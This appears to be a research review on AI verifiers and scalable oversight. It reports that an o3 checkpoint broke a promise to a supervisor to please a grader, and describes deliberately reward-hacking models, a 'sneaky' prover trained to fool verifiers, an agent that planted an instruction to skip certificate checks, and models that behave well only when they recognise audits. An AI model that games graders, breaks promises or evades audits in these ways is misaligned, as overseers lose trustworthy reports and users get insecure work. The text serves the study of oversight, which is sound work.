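*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) suggests another way to use computing power on a single hard problem that lacks a good verifier. One copy of Qwen3-8B invents easier programming problems related to the target, along with programs that solve them, and a second copy trains on these problems before attempting the target. The tests come from running those programs, so training never relies on a verifier for the target. When no such verifier was available, the share of correct attempts rose by 35 percentage points. The method didn't help when the original model almost never solved the target problem, and it only works in subjects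 where a computer can check the invented problems.

### More attempts or more checks?

Within each round, a system can use its compute to write solutions or to judge them. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared two kinds of verifier for a 32B generator. One was a 1.5B model that reads a solution and returns a score without writing anything. They trained it on solutions that a program had checked against known answers. The other, Heimdall, is a 32B model trained as a verifier, which reasons in writing before giving its verdict.

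Scoring 32 solutions to a competition problem took about 2% as much compute as writing them, while one written check of each took about 155% as much. With the compute needed for 32 solutions with written checks, a developer could produce and score about 80 solutions. The scores were unreliable on their own. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions gave 60.8% accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote, because the verifier often gives a wrong solution the top score. Combining votes with scores raised accuracy to 69.1%.

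With equal compute, scores plus votes did better than written checks up to a budget of about 35 solutions per problem. Beyond that, more attempts added little, and written checks did better. These experiments only selected among finished answers, so they don't show that written critiques are a poor use of compute in a refinement loop, where the generator needs to know what to revise and a score doesn't include that information.

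Repeating a check and taking the majority verdict can lower precision when each call is more likely than not to accept a wrong answer. Suppose each call to a judge has a 60% chance of accepting the wrong answer to the sequence problem, 1010, and a 95% chance of accepting the correct one, 1347. A majority of nine independent calls accepts 1010 about 73% of the time and 1347 almost always. If half of the attempts are correct, precision falls from 61% to 58%. If each call had only a 40% chance of accepting 1010, the majority would accept it about 27% of the time, and precision would rise from 70% to 79%.

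Iyengar gives the exact condition. If T₁ and F₁ are the true- and false-positive rates of one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ are those of a majority of k calls, repeated checking lowers the precision that a long run of attempts can reach when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

On MATH-500, going from one call to nine increased acceptances of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by 3%. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, although average precision hardly changed. On GPQA, the same change reduced acceptances of wrong answers by 25% and increased those of correct answers by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, it raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. Lee and Liang's rule requires unanimity, which can't raise the false-positive rate but does reject correct solutions more often. If a correct solution has a 95% chance of passing each of 15 independent verdicts, it passes them all only 46% of the time.

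No fixed division of compute worked in every case. In Iyengar's tests, each judge call used as much compute as a new attempt, and making nine calls per attempt was never the best choice, even on GPQA. With only one attempt at each software problem, using a verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct programs and there was no second attempt.

Iyengar's planning method first measures the generators and verifiers on a sample of problems with known answers, then calculates the best way to divide a given compute budget. In every setting, some version of the method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The sample has to resemble the problems the method will be used on, which is hard to arrange when nobody can grade those problems.

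### The price of rare false acceptances

On hard problems, a verifier needs a very low false-positive rate, because wrong attempts far outnumber correct ones. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested existing reward models on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers each model accepted when its threshold was set to accept 1% or 5% of wrong answers.

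| Problems | Reward model | Correct accepted at 1% | Correct accepted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard MATH-500 | Qwen PRM | 15% | 54% |
| Hard MATH-500 | InternLM2 | 2% | 7% |
| Hard GPQA | ArmorRM | 3% | 5% |
| Hard GPQA | Qwen PRM | 2% | 3% |

At the 1% setting, even the best model rejected 85% of correct answers. With an average of two attempts per MATH-500 problem, a perfect verifier would have found correct answers to 25.6% of the problems, while the Qwen model found them for 3.5%. Loosening the threshold to 5% raised this to 12.6% and lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct only from about 70% to 64%. Neither setting was useful on the science questions, because the models accepted correct answers hardly more often than wrong ones.

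These verifiers weren't trained on the generator's own mistakes, so a self-trained one might do better. Wu and Raghunathan's verifier was several times as precise as the untrained one at equal coverage, but they don't report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

Verifier errors also affect how a system should divide its attempts among problems. Many published methods give the hardest problems the most attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, adding one attempt to a planned k raises the chance of solving the problem by p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest when p = 1/(k + 1). A 16th attempt helps most on a problem that the model solves about 6% of the time, and adds almost nothing on one that it never solves.

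Bae used a related model's earlier results to estimate which problems were solvable. With a perfect verifier and an average of 16 attempts per problem, concentrating attempts on those problems raised the share of problems that a very small model solved from 14% to 27%. In a test with simulated verifier errors, rejecting 20% of correct answers did no harm, but accepting 5% of wrong ones removed nearly all of the gain. Attempts on a problem stop once an answer is accepted, even if it is wrong. At the 5% rate, 56% of the problems that the model can't solve would end this way within 16 attempts. A verification–refinement loop has the same weakness.

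### The missing scaling curve

None of the studies discussed here trains verifiers across a wide range of sizes and subjects while keeping everything else fixed. The available results suggest that the benefit may shrink with size. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiments, training to judge improved verdicts by 16.7 points at 1.5B parameters, 5.9 at 3B and 5.0 at 7B. With Wu and Raghunathan's 8B generator, moving from a 4B to an 8B trained verifier added only one point. Bai and colleagues' critic improved by less than three points between 9B and 35B. These figures come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be combined into a single trend.

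A proper experiment could train verifiers with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 billion parameters by the same method, on the same problems. Each size would need two controls: the untrained model, and a copy trained only to solve problems, since Chen and colleagues' 7B model learned to judge almost as well that way. All the models would then judge the same solutions, written by weak and strong generators from their own model family and another. About 10% of each generator's solutions should be correct, because precision depends heavily on that share.

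The experiment should include subjects where checking is easier than solving and others where it may not be, such as competition mathematics, programming, open-ended science questions and facts. Multiple-choice questions would be a poor test because each rejection makes the next guess easier. The most informative result would be the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. With 10,000 wrong solutions per subject, the standard error of that false-positive rate would be only 0.1 percentage points. The experiment should also compare the final accuracy of complete loops with that of training the generator for longer or running more rounds, using the same total compute, including training, in each case.

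If the trained verifiers kept a steady lead over both controls as the models grew, developers would have good reason to invest in verifier training for their largest models. If the copies trained only to solve problems caught up, developers could spend that compute on the generator instead. If the lead held in mathematics but disappeared on factual questions, that would suggest the training teaches models to use checks that already exist, but can't make checking easier than answering when both take the same knowledge.

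## Does a self-trained verifier let people oversee the model?

Oversight can be meant to give developers a training signal that makes a model more capable, or to help the people who rely on the model's work decide whether to trust it. A verifier that works well for training can still be a poor check on that work.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wording that it usually misreads. The verifier, a copy of the same model, accepts every correct answer. It rejects 90% of the wrong answers to the ordinary questions, but it misreads the other 100 in the same way and accepts every wrong answer to them. Training on its verdicts might have this effect:

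| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 900 ordinary questions | 450 | 810 |
| Correct answers to the 100 misread questions | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answers in total | 540 | 180 |
| Wrong answers that the verifier catches | 405 (75%) | 81 (45%) |

Training with the verifier raises the model's accuracy from 46% to 82%, so the verifier works well as a training signal. But it has become a worse check on the model's answers, because training mostly removed the errors it could catch. A person who trusts its verdicts now accepts 99 wrong answers, 90 of which come from misreadings.

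Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cite evidence that the scores a system uses to accept its own updates can rise while its real accuracy falls. They also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent could rewrite another's instructions. Some tasks involved servers with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Even after further improvement on a clean set of tasks, later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, which a score based only on task completion would not reflect.

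### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 solutions by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Among solutions with correct answers, 50% of Mistral-7B's, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's had flawed reasoning. Even in grade-school mathematics, the shares ranged from 44% to 63%. These figures depend on the paper's threshold for "flawed", and the models are old and small.

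A verifier that learns from known answers earns its full reward for accepting all of these solutions. This doesn't harm a user who only needs the final answer, but it could mislead someone who wants to reuse the argument or who reads the reasoning to predict what the model will do on other tasks. Self-trained verification might do better, because its teacher can compare individual steps with a reference. But Wu and Raghunathan judged verdicts by final answers, so their results don't show whether the verifier rejects bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

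### Shared blind spots

A self-trained verifier usually starts as a copy or close relative of the generator, and models tend to accept mistakes from their own family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far this problem extends beyond families. Their measure, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

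Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. If every question has m options and the models put average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the correct one, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. They would then agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they agree on 75% of questions, κ is 0.28. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always give the same answer.

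Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is because accurate models are more similar to good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% correct compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

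Using a verifier from another developer should help, but perhaps less as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and older models, and they don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the biased scores.

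Differences between models also seem to help training. In a separate experiment, strong models trained on labels from weaker models gained more on tasks where the strong and weak models had made different mistakes. Differences in accuracy explained part of this relationship, but it remained after controlling for them. This gives developers a second reason to want a verifier that differs from the generator.

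### Models that learn to please the grader

A generator that trains on verdicts might learn to do good work or to figure out what the grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain Python style and users who prefer the alternative. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

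gap = (rate of the style when only the grader wants it) − (rate of the style when only the users want it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. In other versions, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The training run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

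They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in 9% when the documents swapped the two preferences. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

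To validate the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, the user-pleasing model appeared to favour the grader slightly, which they attribute to weak training of that model. For two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

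None of these experiments used a self-trained verifier, and most tests involved code, but the result is relevant to any training that depends on a grader. Replacing a learned verifier with known answers removes the reward for fooling the verifier, though the model can still learn to look for whatever earns the reward. In one transcript, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and it answered 4 because a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewards even numbers.

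As a result, people who rely on a check can no longer use a good score to distinguish a model that does what they want from one that behaves well because it expects grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends auditing checkpoints during training instead of waiting for the finished model.

### Solutions that people can check

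Another approach is to train the generator to write solutions that a person can judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why ordinary training may not produce such solutions. They rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It became accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged its work less accurately and more slowly than the original model's.

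Their alternative is a *prover–verifier game*:

1. A small verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. A much larger model, the *prover*, plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

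In the main study, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgments. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the last round, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. In a smaller pilot study, people also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. Everyone in the pilot saw the rounds in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

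The prover-verifier game has limits that matter for self-trained verification. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the solutions became hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a similar verifier, although poor training settings could also explain the result. Wu and Raghunathan's main system likewise uses a generator and a verifier of equal size. The game also needs known answers. When the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, the verifier generally became harder to fool, but the pilot study found no significant improvement in people's judgments.

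Training for legibility also reduced accuracy, to about 60% compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided it by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to find correct answers, and the translator then rewrites its solution for the verifier while keeping the answer. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it unusually convincing. With small models, the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a version of the older game.

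Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Even if the translations are easier to check, they don't show how the solver reached its answer. That hardly matters for a mathematical proof, which a reader can judge without knowing how the solver found it, but it matters more if the reader wants to know whether the model was trying to please a grader.

### Judging critiques of critiques

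People may also find it easier to judge a critique than a solution. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to several levels of critique. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question, explains which reasoning is sound and gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two such critiques, and a third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques.

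They first tried this with 32 graduates and no AI. On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques (the second level) and 94% for the third level. Some of this gain comes from the extra work, since each level builds on several earlier judgments. A majority vote among five direct answers, which takes about as much effort as one second-level critique, reached 82%. On the other four tasks, second-level critiques beat that vote by 2 to 5 points.

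Next, people judged the work of Qwen models on questions that were harder for the people than for the models. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Task and model | Person alone | Person reads answers | Person also reads critiques | Person also reads critiques of critiques | Model's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 | 50.8 |
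| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 68.0 |

People who saw the models' output usually outperformed the models, which is encouraging. But most of their improvement came from reading the answers, and the last level of critique made three of the four results worse. Many of these differences are also small, since the percentages are consistent with a set of 64 questions, where each question is worth about 1.6 percentage points.

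The method is weakest when the material contains no correct answer. In Wen and colleagues' tests with models as critics, Gemma2 9B recovered the correct answer 13.6% of the time when both answers were wrong, and Qwen2.5 14B did so 1.1% of the time. At the third level, when both inputs were wrong, the rates were 2.7% and 1.3%. They report no such breakdown for people. If a generator and its critics all miss the same mistake, a person at the top of the chain may see only different versions of it.

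### Auditing a verifier with few human judgments

A developer can't have experts grade every verdict, but could use a limited number of judgments to measure how good the verdicts are.

Testing the verifier on planted errors takes the least expert time. The developer takes solutions that experts have already approved and changes one step in each. Since the developer knows where the error is, a program or a quick reading can show whether the verifier rejected the solution and whether its critique named the right step. If it rejects 90 of 100 altered solutions, its true detection rate for such errors is probably between 83% and 94%. The test also needs unaltered solutions, because a verifier that rejects everything would otherwise look perfect.

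Planted errors may be easier to find than the generator's own. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training critics on flawed solutions from a sneaky prover, and these solutions could be used in audits too. The developer also needs experts to grade a sample of the generator's real work, which must be kept out of training. Solutions that the verifier accepted are the most informative, since people will rely on them. In the opening example, 100 randomly chosen accepted answers would include about 11 wrong ones, nearly all from misreadings, so the audit would quickly reveal a problem that never shows up in the verifier's output.

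Verifiers from other model families can help experts find doubtful cases. If two verifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so those cases are worth an expert's review. But capable models share some mistakes, so experts also need to sample cases where all the verifiers agree.

The results should report the model's ability separately from the verifier's reliability, as Yang and colleagues recommend for evaluations of self-improving models. In the opening example, publishing only the model's accuracy would hide the verifier's decline.

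### When are a few checks enough?

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the best argument for spot checks. It applies to computations that draw on many separate judgments, such as a review of hundreds of pages of company records for breaches of the law. Suppose the conclusion would stay the same even if a share ε of the judgments were wrong. A model that defends a false conclusion must then get more than that share wrong. The chance that n random checks all miss the errors is less than about (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 5%, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding an error, whether the computation involves a thousand judgments or a million.

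The protocol also requires a proof, which software can check, that the reported judgments lead to the conclusion. The verifier resets the model to a saved state before each question, so the model's answer can't depend on the other questions. In a test with up to 67 million judgments, the verifier needed a median of about 76 checks to limit the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. So few checks are enough only if the conclusion would still hold with roughly 30% of the judgments wrong. A simple image classifier supplied the judgments, so the test didn't measure how reliably people would supply them.

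Many arguments are much more fragile. A single false step can ruin a proof with 1,000 steps, and 60 random checks have only a 6% chance of including it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people also make mistakes, even when a procedure specifies exactly what to check. If 1% of accepted solutions are wrong, an expert who checks 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but only a 78% chance if the expert misses errors half the time.

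An audit that the model can recognise may measure only how it behaves during audits. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise far more often when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Resetting the model to a saved state removes its memory of earlier questions but doesn't stop it from recognising an audit. More checks of the same kind wouldn't help, so the audit has to look like ordinary work.

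Spot checks are a good way to estimate how often a verifier errs on routine work, if experts can judge the sample. They give much less reason to trust a single long argument, or to rule out rare misbehaviour by a model that can tell when people are checking.
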